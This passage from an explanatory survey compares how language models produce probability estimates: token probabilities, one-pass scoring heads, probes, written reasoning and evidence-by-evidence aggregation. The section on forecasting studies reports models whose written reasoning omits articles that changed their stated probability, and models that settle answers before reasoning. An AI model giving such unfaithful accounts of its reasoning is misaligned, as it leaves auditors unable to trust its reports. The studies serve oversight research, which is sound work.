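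The training targets also preserve small differences. Wang and colleagues replace each correct probability with a bell curve centred on it, then divide the area under the curve among the bins. With ten bins and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 54% of the area falls in the bin from 30% to 40% whether the correct probability is 31% or 39%. But when it is 31%, the lower bins get 42% of the area and the higher bins get 4%, and when it is 39%, those shares are reversed.

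Few texts come with a known probability, so the researchers supplemented human judgments with estimates from several LLMs that reasoned in writing. Where these estimates disagreed widely, another LLM rated the reasoning behind each one, and estimates with better reasoning were given more weight in the training target. The finished model learns from these reasoned estimates but returns only a number. Because its targets are judgments rather than recorded outcomes, it can also learn mistakes that the other models share.

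The training also uses pairs of cases where only the order is known. If case 1 should get a higher probability than case 2, the penalty is

$$\max\{0,\ \delta - (\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2)\}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest acceptable gap. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.10 and a model estimates a 40% chance of a late arrival with report A and 35% without it. The order is right, but the gap is too small, so the penalty is 0.05. The penalty disappears once the gap reaches 10 points, although the correct gap is 30. Ranking pairs can therefore teach a model the direction of an update, but they say little about its size.

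Wang and colleagues report that their best model outperformed earlier prompting methods and fine-tuned models on several kinds of task, including matching human estimates, ranking statements by plausibility and supplying probabilities for larger chains of reasoning. Their method shows that an estimate from one pass can be fine-grained. But agreement with human estimates and correct rankings don't establish that each item of evidence moves the estimate by the right amount.

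### What a token probability stands for

Unless a model has had special training, it is unclear whether a token's probability describes an event at all. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) separates three quantities that people often treat as the same. The table applies this distinction to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of "heads" |
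|---|---|---|
| Completion | How people continue a text about the coin | Above 70% if people write "heads" more often than the coin lands that way |
| Response | The best single answer to "How will it land?" | 100% |
| Event | The coin | 70% |

Pre-training teaches a model the completion distribution. That distribution matches the event distribution only if the training texts report events faithfully and as often as they happen. Wagner and Abend give the example of bananas, which language models tend to describe as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

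Post-training moves a model towards the response distribution because it rewards good answers. The best strategy for guessing how the coin will land is to guess heads every time. A model that learns this perfectly puts all its probability on "heads", which is correct behaviour for a model whose job is to answer questions.

As a result, token probabilities can respond poorly to evidence. In the shipping case, the best single answer is "on time" at both the 20% prior and 33.3%. A perfect answerer would give "late" a probability of 0% in both cases, so the reports would seem to have no effect. If further evidence then raised the true probability from 49% to 51%, the probability of "late" would jump from 0% to 100%. Real models are less extreme, but a developer can't assume that their token probabilities change smoothly with the evidence.

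Wagner and Abend note that asking the model to write a probability can avoid this problem, because the question is then about the event. Success depends on how well the model reasons about events, and the written probabilities need not add up to 100%.

There is also a case for token probabilities. Wang and colleagues point out that models tend to write a few common values, such as 10% or 75%. If a weak report should raise an estimate from 20% to 22%, a token probability can show that change, which is too small for a model that writes only multiples of five. But the same paper cites earlier comparisons in which written estimates were generally the most accurate, despite some overconfidence.

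Chen and Li compared token probabilities with written ones on problems with exact answers, using Mistral and OLMo, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Mistral's token probabilities were further from the truth than its written ones by 11 percentage points on average, while OLMo showed no clear difference. Each comparison covers only about 60 of the 200 problems because the models often failed to write a valid set of probabilities. Token probabilities avoid this failure because the developer can always renormalise them.

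Training can also change what a one-pass number means. If a developer trains an output head on the outcomes of past cases with a strictly proper score, the head's expected score is best when it outputs the event's probability. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) describes an open model called Laya that combines such scoring with a single forward pass. The number's meaning still depends on the training cases, because a head trained to choose the right label for a text learns to estimate the probability that a label is right, which may differ from the probability that a shipment will be late.

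### A test with exact answers

Chen and Li tested numbers computed in one pass on 1,000 small artificial worlds. Each world describes a population of four groups and gives the size of each group. Some worlds also include evidence, such as a sensor reading, and the probability of that evidence in each group. The model receives all the information needed to calculate the correct answer with a formula.

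In one world, the groups have 67, 85, 9 and 79 members, and the sensor reading has a probability of 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2 in them. Multiplying each count by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5. The event in question covers the first two groups, so its probability is

$$\frac{33.5 + 76.5}{158.5} \approx 0.694$$

The researchers put this question to Jev, a commercial decision service that TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Users send Jev a description of a situation and a question with a fixed type of answer. Jev returned 0.84 when the question was whether the event was true, and 0.97 when the question was a choice between the event and its opposite.

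The difference matters if someone acts on the answer. Suppose a wrong decision carries a loss of 1 and passing the case to a person carries a loss of 0.10, so an automatic decision is worthwhile only above 90%. With the answer of 0.84, the case goes to a person. With the answer of 0.97, the decision is an automatic "yes", with an expected loss of 0.306. Chen and Li chose this world because the two answers led to different actions, so it isn't typical, but the same kind of change happened in 32.8% of all worlds.

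The main comparison also included Kev and the two versions of Qwen3.5-4B. For both Qwen models, the researchers renormalised the probabilities of the answer tokens. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| System | Distance from the exact answer | Claim and opposite: distance from a total of 100% | Change when options are reordered | Change when irrelevant details are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
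| Kev | 23.5 | 50.5 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen, base | 37.4 | 11.6 | 32.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, post-trained | 32.0 | 80.0 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Jev | 26.8 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

The first column of errors measures how much probability a system put on the wrong outcomes. If the correct probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, an answer of 70%, 20% and 10% has an error of 20 points.

Kev had the smallest average error, but its probabilities for a claim and its opposite were much less consistent than Jev's. The post-trained Qwen model was the least consistent. Its two probabilities added up to 180% on average instead of 100%, so a typical claim and its opposite each got about 90%. At least one probability in such a pair must be wrong by 40 points or more.

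Each answer obeyed the laws of probability, because the softmax makes "yes" and "no" add up to 100% within a request. But it can't make the answers to different requests agree, so a developer who checks only that each output is a valid set of probabilities would miss the contradiction.

Part of the problem may lie in how the researchers read the answers. When they reversed the order of "yes" and "no" and swapped the tokens that stood for them, the post-trained Qwen model's contradiction fell from 80 points to 44. The position of the options, their tokens, or both must have affected the result, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. A 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues, which Chen and Li cite, also found that the identity and order of the options can distort such probabilities. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks* describes one remedy, which is to repeat the question with the options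 in different positions and average the results, but this takes several passes instead of one.

The models' probabilities depended on the context they were given. In a separate check, removing the context changed Kev's probabilities by an average of 29.6 points and the post-trained Qwen model's by 22.7. This doesn't show that the context moved the probabilities by the right amount. Chen and Li measured the error of the final probability rather than the size of each update, so the errors in the table could come from a wrong starting point, a wrong response to the evidence or both.

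Chen and Li's worlds also require arithmetic that a model may handle badly in a single pass, because the network has a fixed number of layers and can't write down intermediate results. The ProteinWorld tests showed the same weakness, and reasoning largely removed it in the simple version of the game. In a small follow-up on at most 15 worlds per question type, Chen and Li let Qwen reason before they read its answer tokens. The average error fell for all five types, but the probability then came from thousands of passes.

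These failures don't establish a general limit on numbers computed in one pass. The three local systems all derive from the same small Qwen model, the worlds are artificial, and *Probability Contracts* is a preprint. *Bongard* (2026), a paper on training machine intuition, cites earlier work in which networks learned to reason step by step within one pass. For any fixed set of documents, there is some correct probability, and a network could in principle learn to compute it directly.

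### Is Jev a one-pass model?

Evidence about one-pass methods is clearest for Kev and the Qwen models. According to *Our Own Jev*, a model with Kev's head computes its internal numbers once and reads the answer from them. Qwen's answer probabilities come from a single next-token prediction.

How Jev works internally is less certain. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks* reports that TypeSafe AI describes it as answering in parallel instead of writing one token after another, which is consistent with a single pass but doesn't prove it. *More Features Are Not More Evidence* (2026) treats Jev as a sealed system and notes that the company has not published the architecture.

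Outside accounts of Jev's design also conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) attributes to TypeSafe a design in which every token can draw on the text before and after it. *Bongard* cites an outsider who inferred from Jev's behaviour that each token draws only on earlier text, as in most chatbots. Jev's results are therefore evidence about a service that returns only probabilities, but not necessarily about one-pass computation.

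The systems also differ in how easily an auditor can repeat a result. Kev and the Qwen models, which ran locally, gave identical answers to identical requests. Jev's answers to identical requests differed by an average of 1.9 points, and only 745 of 1,000 repeated pairs agreed to within 2 points. With a local one-pass model, an auditor can remove one report, rerun the model once and attribute the whole change to the edited prompt. The removal and Shapley methods above therefore take far less computation than for models that write at length.

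### What a single number leaves out

As noted earlier, quite different sets of reports can produce the same estimate of 33.3%. The difference matters most to an auditor when strong reports cancel out. Suppose one buyer has a prior of 50% and no reports. A second buyer has the same prior and two strong reports. One report makes a late arrival 20 times as probable as a punctual one, and the other does the opposite. Both buyers should estimate 50%.

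If the port withdraws the report that points to punctuality, the second buyer's estimate rises to 95.2%. The first buyer has no report that could be withdrawn. The second buyer should find out why two good sources disagree, and the first should look for a source. A probability of 50% is not enough to tell which situation applies.

More decimal places wouldn't solve this. A probability rounded to the nearest percent has 101 possible values, while ten reports that may each be present or absent form 1,024 combinations, so some combinations must share a value. An unrounded probability has many more possible values, but the two buyers' estimates are equal at any precision.

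Philosophers have long distinguished the direction in which evidence points from the amount of it. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the amount the weight of the evidence. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but on Keynes's account it always adds weight. (The studies of biological results described earlier use "weight" differently, for how far a result moves the log-odds.)

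James Joyce, a philosopher of probability, argues in "How Probabilities Reflect Evidence" (2005) that the weight of evidence shows in how stable a probability is when more evidence arrives. Suppose one person knows nothing about a coin's bias and considers every bias equally likely, while another starts the same way but then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the first person's probability of heads on the following toss rises to 66.7%, but the second person's only to 50.05%.

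An estimate's stability doesn't always show how much evidence it rests on, though. A further independent report with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move both buyers from 50% to 80%, because the shift in log-odds doesn't depend on how they reached 50%. The difference between the buyers appears only when someone removes or questions the earlier evidence. A test of how a model responds to the next report can therefore miss a difference that matters for an audit.

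Reporting a second number, the spread of the model's distribution, might help with part of the problem. The model that Wang and colleagues trained computes a distribution over bins and then averages it, and the average doesn't show whether a 50% estimate came from one narrow peak or from probability spread over many bins. But the spread wouldn't identify any report. It also partly reflects how much the LLMs that produced the training estimates disagreed, so a wide spread need not mean that the evidence is thin.

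### One-pass models that show their evidence

The loss comes from reporting only the final number, rather than from computing it in one pass. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, shows this clearly. It multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient, adds the results in log-odds and converts the total to a probability. For the shipping case, a suitable model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.39 + 1.39a - 0.69b$$

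where $a$ is 1 if the buyer has report A and 0 otherwise, and $b$ does the same for report B. This is the same log-odds sum that made the buyer's own estimate traceable, and the model computes it in a single step.

The same layout also distinguishes the two buyers at 50% without a rerun. The first buyer's sum contains only the starting value of 0, while the second's also includes entries of +3.00 and −3.00.

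Like the scorecard described earlier, such a model is sensitive only to the inputs its designer included. It will double-count an exact copy of report A if the copy has its own input with the same coefficient. It also can't read a message from a port agent, so a person or a language model first has to decide whether the message counts as report A. If a language model decides, its answer needs its own trace.

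*Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to richer data from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Its diagnostic model summarises its evidence by time and by location on the scalp, because a specialist checking a recording wants to know when and where an abnormality appeared.

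A pre-trained network converts the recording into a grid of internal numbers, arranged by time and electrode. One set of adjustable gates then gives each stretch of time a value between 0 and 1, and another set does the same for each electrode. A low value suppresses that part of the recording. The results form a time summary and an electrode summary.

Each summary goes to an "expert", a small network that produces a bell curve over a shared set of hidden quantities. The centre of the curve is the expert's best estimate, and a narrower curve indicates greater certainty. The model multiplies the two experts' curves by a broad starting curve centred on zero, which is why the design is called a product of experts. The final classifier receives only the combined result, so it can't use any other information from the pre-trained network.

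For each hidden quantity, the combined estimate is a weighted average. If the experts have means $\mu_t$ and $\mu_c$ and variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$, then

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha_t\,\mu_t/\sigma_t^2 + \alpha_c\,\mu_c/\sigma_c^2}{1 + \alpha_t/\sigma_t^2 + \alpha_c/\sigma_c^2}$$

The constants $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_c$, both between 0 and 1, reduce the experts' influence. Suppose both constants are 0.5, the time expert has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and the electrode expert has a mean of −0.4 and a variance of 0.5. The denominator is then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The time expert gets half the weight, and the electrode expert and the starting curve get a quarter each. The combined estimate is 0.4, and an auditor can see how much each expert contributed.

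The constants guard against double counting. Both experts draw on the same recording, so treating them as independent would make the combined result too certain. In a simplified case where their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the researchers prove that the correct constant is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

Independent experts keep their full influence. As the experts become closer to exact copies, the constant falls towards 0.5, so that two copies count as one. The researchers also use 0.5 as a cautious setting because they don't know the true correlation, which varies between recordings.

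The auditor can use these intermediate values to distinguish two cases that could lead to the same final probability. If there is little usable evidence, the starting curve gets most of the weight. If the evidence is strong but conflicting, the experts get most of the weight and their curves lie far apart. The researchers measure the distance between the curves as a sign of conflict between the experts.

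The paper also tests whether the visible route matters. One test removes the parts of the recording with the highest gate values, or adds them back to a blank recording, and measures the effect on performance. Another switches off an expert. These tests are needed because the gates can settle on the same pattern for every patient, which would look orderly but select nothing specific to the recording. The paper reports accuracy competitive with unrestricted classifiers on six diagnostic tasks. It also reports better results in tests of the selected evidence than representative methods that explain a prediction afterwards.

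The guarantee covers only part of the model. It starts after the pre-trained network, which may already have mixed signals from different times and electrodes, so a gate labelled with one second could pass on information from another. The final classifier adds a further step, so an expert's weight is not its contribution to the log-odds of a diagnosis. The researchers also state that the guarantee doesn't make the selected evidence medically correct.

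A language model with a similar head would have the same problem. By the time the network has processed report B, its internal numbers for that report can also contain information from report A. Gates on the two reports would then show which internal numbers the head used, but not which report the information came from. Processing each report separately would prevent this mixing, but the head would then have to detect whether report B repeats or contradicts report A, because the network no longer could.

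## Do written reasoning and internal activations show what moved the number?

Written reasoning usually mentions some of the evidence behind an estimate, but it can omit evidence that changed the estimate. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activations. On one forecasting model, a probe's estimates were better calibrated than the stated probabilities, and they often reflected changes that the written reasoning omitted. But a probe returns only another number, so an auditor still has to remove evidence and rerun the model to find out which evidence affected the estimate.

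### The case for written reasoning

In the shipping case, a model might write that the queue at the port makes a delay more likely, that the punctual departure partly offsets this, and that the probability of a late arrival is therefore 33%. This chain of thought includes both reports and the direction of each effect. A colleague can check it against the reports without access to the model.

Reasoning can also improve the estimate. In ProteinWorld, it moved Gemma 4 31B's estimate from 64.3% to the correct 96.7%. One model's reasoning can help a second model too. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that revises another model's forecasts so that related ones agree. On one of three measures, the revisions improved the forecasts by 9.3% when the system could read the first model's reasoning and by 2.7% when it couldn't. The other two measures changed little.

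Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues consider reading the chain of thought one of the best current techniques for AI safety. They also built nine tasks in which GPT-5.2 read chains of thought. It did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of cases, and probes and simple word counts often did better.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful by omitting a report that moved the estimate or by crediting one that had no effect. These faults may not be visible in the text, so testers change the evidence and check whether the reasoning changes along with the number.

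### Does the reasoning change when the evidence does?

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues ran such tests on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to forecast. The questions came from OpenForesight, the dataset from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). One question is where a rapper's first court hearing will take place. The model reads several news articles, reasons in writing, names an answer and states the probability that the answer is correct.

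In the removal test, the researchers deleted one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They ran each version three times and averaged the stated probabilities. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, beyond its normal variation between runs of the same prompt.

Deleting one article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of these 460, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs, so a reader comparing the two texts would have had no sign that the article mattered. Across all comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in wording was only 0.215.

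The 23% figure is rough. The researchers compared words and sequences of characters, so a change from "likely" to "unlikely" would count as almost no difference. Chance can also produce apparent effects when each version has only three runs. If single runs had a standard deviation of 6 points, about three in ten articles with no influence would still seem to move the probability by more than 5 points.

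The test could also miss unfaithful reasoning in other ways. The remaining 77% of cases aren't necessarily faithful, because the written reasoning may change without giving the deleted article as a reason. The model may also switch to a different answer with the same stated probability, which the test counts as no effect.

In the insertion test, the researchers added one misleading article to the prompt for each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote the articles and judged whether the reasoning mentioned them. The table shows the share of questions with each result.

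| | Reasoning mentions the article | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast resists the article | 14.7% | 1.6% |

A question counts as a mention if any of its three runs cited the article. Among individual runs that followed the article, 3.8% didn't mention it.

The reasoning therefore usually mentioned the inserted article, which is good for traceability. But the forecasts shifted towards almost any plausible article, whatever its quality, which is bad for sensitivity, although a model that can't recognise a fabricated article has some reason to believe it. The low rate of omission doesn't contradict the removal test, because omission is measured by whether the reasoning mentions the article, while the removal test measures whether the wording changes.

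### Reading confidence from activations

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would turn out to be correct from its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for the tokens. Their simplest probe averages the activations $x_i$ over all $N$ tokens, multiplies the result by learned weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$f = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\right) + b$$

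The probe for Eternis-Forecaster is more complex and also uses how pairs of internal activations vary together across the text. It takes activations from layer 21 of 36, late in the reasoning.

The table compares stated probabilities with probes. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability and the share of correct answers, across groups of forecasts with similar probabilities. The ranking score is the same one used in the PRISM tests, but here it measures how well correct answers are separated from wrong ones.

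| Model | Calibration error: stated, probe | Ranking score: stated, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093, 0.044 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287, 0.054 | 0.67, 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255, 0.102 | 0.69, 0.78 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. A developer with a record of past forecasts could correct much of this overconfidence without a probe. In a separate mathematics experiment with a Qwen3-8B model trained for calibration, corrected stated probabilities had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143).

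The gain in calibration appeared not only in Eternis-Forecaster but also in the two GLM models, which had no special training in forecasting for this study. The GLM models' probes also ranked answers better, but some of the reasoning had already revealed the answer or the probability. When those runs were excluded, the advantage in ranking was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air. The researchers didn't repeat the removal and insertion tests on the GLM models. The researchers work at Eternis, which made the forecaster, and Goodfire, whose automated research platform ran the experiments with human feedback.

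Sarfati and colleagues also recorded how a similar probe's output changed when they removed or inserted an article. The output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 83.6% of 1,792 cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, it still did so 78.5% of the time.

The result adds evidence that the activations contain traces of influences missing from the written reasoning. Leaving out an influence isn't necessarily lying, though the researchers describe the probe as a "lie detector". The 83.6% measures agreement between the probe and the stated probability, not whether either moved in the right direction. To get this result, the researchers had to run the model with and without the article, and the stated probabilities from those runs already show the article's effect. A probe reading from a single run wouldn't identify the article as the influence.

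### How much of the forecast exists before the reasoning?

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether reasoning changed the forecasts of a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They put an empty reasoning section at the start of its reply, which forced it to answer immediately. They compared ten immediate answers with ten reasoned ones for each question.

| Question set | Immediate answer matches the most common reasoned answer | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
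|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

On the OpenForesight questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points and corrected just 4% of wrong immediate answers. In a related paper, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso found that probes could predict the answers of models trained to follow instructions from their activations at the last token before the reasoning began.

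Written reasoning can be faithful even when the model reaches its answer before it starts writing. The model processes every article before it writes its first word, and the reasoning may correctly describe how those articles affected the answer. But if the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning, the soundness of the written steps doesn't prove that they produced the answer.

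Reasoning helped only a little here, probably because this task differs from ProteinWorld, where reasoning corrected large errors. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right on 86–94% of questions when an article contained the correct answer and on roughly 30% when none did. Finding an answer in an article takes little calculation, and reasoning can't supply a missing article. In ProteinWorld, the model had all the information but needed several steps of arithmetic to use it.

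The researchers used this difference to save computation. When the immediate answers were concentrated on one candidate, a simple classifier could skip the reasoning, which saved 30–47% of the generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

### Does the cited passage justify the confidence?

An auditor can also check whether the cited evidence is strong enough to justify the confidence stated in the reasoning. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an information budget. A model writes its reasoning as a series of claims, each with a cited passage and a stated confidence $o$. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the text supports each claim, once with the cited passage visible ($p_1$) and once with it hidden ($p_0$).

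The test uses the KL divergence, introduced earlier for ProteinWorld. For a claim that is either supported or not, the divergence between probabilities $a$ and $b$ in bits is

$$D(a \parallel b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The stated confidence requires $D(o \parallel p_0)$ bits, and the passage supplies $D(p_1 \parallel p_0)$ bits. The claim is under budget if the passage supplies fewer bits than the confidence requires.

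Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to the claim that the port is congested and cites report A. The verifier gives the claim a probability of 50% with the report hidden ($p_0$) and 70% with it visible. The stated confidence requires 0.71 bits, but the report supplies only 0.12, so the claim fails. Because 70% and 95% are both above $p_0$, the claim would pass only if the verifier's probability with the report visible reached 95%, and the bits measure the size of the shortfall.

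The formula ignores whether evidence raises or lowers the probability. If the model had stated 70% and the report had lowered the verifier's probability from 50% to 10%, the report would supply 0.53 bits, more than the required 0.12, and the claim would pass even though the cited report contradicts it. In the full procedure, the verifier also labels claims as supported or contradicted, which can catch such cases.

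Karim and colleagues tested the budget with a required confidence of 75%. In the first task, a model had to recall a word from earlier in a long prompt, and in the second, it had to answer questions about a text.

| Task | Share that passed | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall over 1,024 tokens, Mistral 7B | 54.8% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Recall over 2,048 tokens, Mistral 7B | 68.6% | 99.5% | 63.7% |
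| Reading comprehension, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 83.3% | 61.5% |

In every task, it was a good sign for the answer if the reasoning passed the test, but reasoning that failed often led to correct answers too. In reading comprehension, nearly four fifths of the reasoning failed, and most of the resulting answers were still correct.

In terms of the buyer's three possible answers to the manager, this test checks the justification for a number, not what influenced it. A verifier can confirm that report A supports a claim even if the first model never used the report. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by finding a suitable citation after settling on its answer.

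### What a probe can establish

A model may not use a quantity even if a probe can read it from the model's activations. Karim and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that assign "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, then, after a long stretch of filler, ask for the first word. Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong word. In those cases, a probe on the final layer still identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

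A probe could similarly show that a model's activations contain report A even though report A had no effect on the estimate. A probe could also predict well for reasons unrelated to the evidence. For example, a probe trained to predict correct answers might learn to recognise topics on which the model is usually right, and it would give a high probability for those topics regardless of what the articles contain.

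The meaning of a probe's output also depends on what the probe was trained to predict. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to predict a model's own output instead of the truth. They gave sequences of numbers to Llama 2 7B and sampled 100 predictions of the next number in each. The probes estimated the mean, median and spread of these predictions from the activations at the end of the sequence, before the model wrote a digit.

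On artificial data, the probes' 90% intervals contained 90.5–91.3% of the model's predictions. The intervals were less reliable on real data, such as records of births and airline passengers. They contained 88.5% of predictions when the probes had trained on other sequences from the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were new to them, and 67.7% when they had trained only on artificial data.

These percentages concern the model's predictions, not the numbers that actually came next. If a model confidently predicts the wrong number, an accurate probe of this kind will give a narrow interval around that number. The probe that Sarfati and colleagues trained instead estimates how often the model is right, which may differ from anything the model uses to choose its answer or its stated probability.

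Neither kind of probe makes a number traceable, because a probe's output doesn't identify any report. Training a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models rarely provide.

### How models compute the confidence they state

Researchers test whether a model uses a quantity by changing the activations and observing the output. Recent experiments of this kind mostly concern a model's confidence in short answers, so they show how that confidence arises but not how reports about an event affect the probability the model assigns to it.

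In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied estimates of whether a model knows the answer to a question. They asked each question 32 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. The experiments covered eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five question sets, most of which required factual recall.

In one experiment, researchers erased the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", from the model's input, then restored the original activations at one point in the network at a time. If the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the "I know" estimate, restoring a point should recover the same fraction of each. For most models, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in the probability of the correct answer. The researchers also switched off whole components, and the effects on accuracy and on the estimate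 matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that the two depend on largely the same parts of the network. But switching off a component can damage a model's language in general, which would affect both without showing a specific link between them. The "I know" estimate came from a probe on the last layer, so the result may not apply to the confidence a model writes down.

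*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model computes its written confidence rating when prompted for it or earlier, while processing the answer. The main model studied, Gemma 3 27B, received a question and its own earlier answer, then rated its confidence without reasoning.

They focused on the line break just after the answer. At that position, the network can use only the earlier text, which doesn't include the later request for a confidence rating. When they replaced a high-confidence answer's activations at the line break with those from a low-confidence answer to another question, its rating fell. Activations from another high-confidence answer had no comparable effect. The activations at the line break therefore carried information specific to confidence.

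The effect was strongest around layer 26 at the line break and appeared in later layers at the point where the model writes its rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The stored result also explained differences in the ratings that the answer's token probabilities didn't. When the researchers hid the answer and restored only the activations at the line break, they recovered only part of the original confidence, so other routes probably contribute.

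If a rating already exists when someone asks for it, an explanation the model writes afterwards may be accurate, but it can't have produced the rating.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of exaggerated ratings in two 3-billion-parameter models. They replaced a model's wrong answer with the right one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged and measured how strongly the model preferred high ratings over low ones. They then focused on cases where this preference fell sharply, although a reliable rating should have risen.

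Removing 3,000 of each model's more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high ratings. Within each model, mostly the same components mattered across different sets of questions. This suggests that part of a model's stated confidence can come from a general tendency to give high ratings, which no document in the prompt would explain.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the activity of ten components while the model rated its answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

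| Change to the components | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Shift their activity by a moderate amount | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Replace their activity with a fixed average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Both changes greatly improved calibration. The fixed average gave the lowest calibration error but not the lowest Brier score. Since the answers were the same, its ratings must have had lower resolution. Replacing a component's activity with an average removes any differences between questions that were carried by that activity.

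## Can a probability be assembled from separately judged pieces of evidence?

A system can ask a language model to judge one piece of evidence at a time, then use a formula to combine the judgments into a probability. Anyone can remove a piece and recalculate, so the estimate is traceable down to the individual pieces. Its sensitivity depends on how well the model judges the strength of each piece and how the formula handles pieces that overlap. Such systems have mostly done better than giving a model all the evidence in a single call, but few of the tests check whether each piece moved the probability by the right amount.

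The buyer's log-odds sum in the shipping case has the same structure, but the buyer knew the likelihood ratios from past records, while a language model has to estimate them.

### How LEAP builds a forecast

Chen and colleagues' method, LEAP, begins after a search has finished and the evidence is fixed. It starts with a prior. If the question concerns a quantity with a reliable record, such as a share price, ordinary software computes the prior from that record. Otherwise, a model estimates it from background knowledge without seeing the evidence. If the prior already reflected a report, that report would be counted twice when the formula added it. If there is no reliable base rate, LEAP uses a neutral prior, such as 25% for each of four options.

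LEAP then makes a separate model call for each evidence item. The call includes the question and that item, but not the other items or the probability so far. The model returns labels for how the item bears on each option, not a forecast, and a fixed table turns the labels into likelihoods. On questions where several options can be true, "strong support" for an option means that the item has a probability of about 0.85 if the option is true and 0.15 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 5.67.

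Asking a model to state the strength of evidence as a number can produce inflated answers, as noted earlier. Labels remove the need for that number, but they are coarse. If a model labels report A as strong support, the table assigns it a ratio of 5.67 instead of its true ratio of 4, and the probability of a late arrival rises from 20% to 58.6% instead of 50%. A report with a true ratio of 20 could get the same label, and the estimate would then rise too little.

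The same call also returns a short key naming the item's source. Software standardises the keys, groups items whose keys contain the same words and keeps one item from each group. LEAP can repeat each call several times and weaken an item's likelihoods if the answers disagree.

The formula then multiplies the prior probability $P_0(k)$ of each option by the likelihoods $L_i(k)$ of the remaining items and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

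$$P(k \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{P_0(k)\prod_i L_i(k)}{\sum_j P_0(j)\prod_i L_i(j)}$$

The experiments used a version with extra weights for different kinds of evidence and a discount for further items that favour the same option. An auditor can see these adjustments, but Chen and colleagues set them by hand, so they need justification, as the likelihoods do.

Finally, LEAP measures each item's contribution by leaving it out and recalculating the forecast. This doesn't require another call to the model, so the contributions contain none of the random variation that complicates removal tests on a whole prompt.

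### A forecast with three options

Suppose a buyer on another route wants to know whether a ship will arrive on time, up to a week late, or more than a week late. The carrier has sent a notice that the ship left on schedule, and the port has published a bulletin reporting a short queue. The table shows the calculation with illustrative likelihoods.

| | On time | Up to a week late | More than a week late |
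|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the notice | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the bulletin | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Posterior | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Posterior without the notice | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
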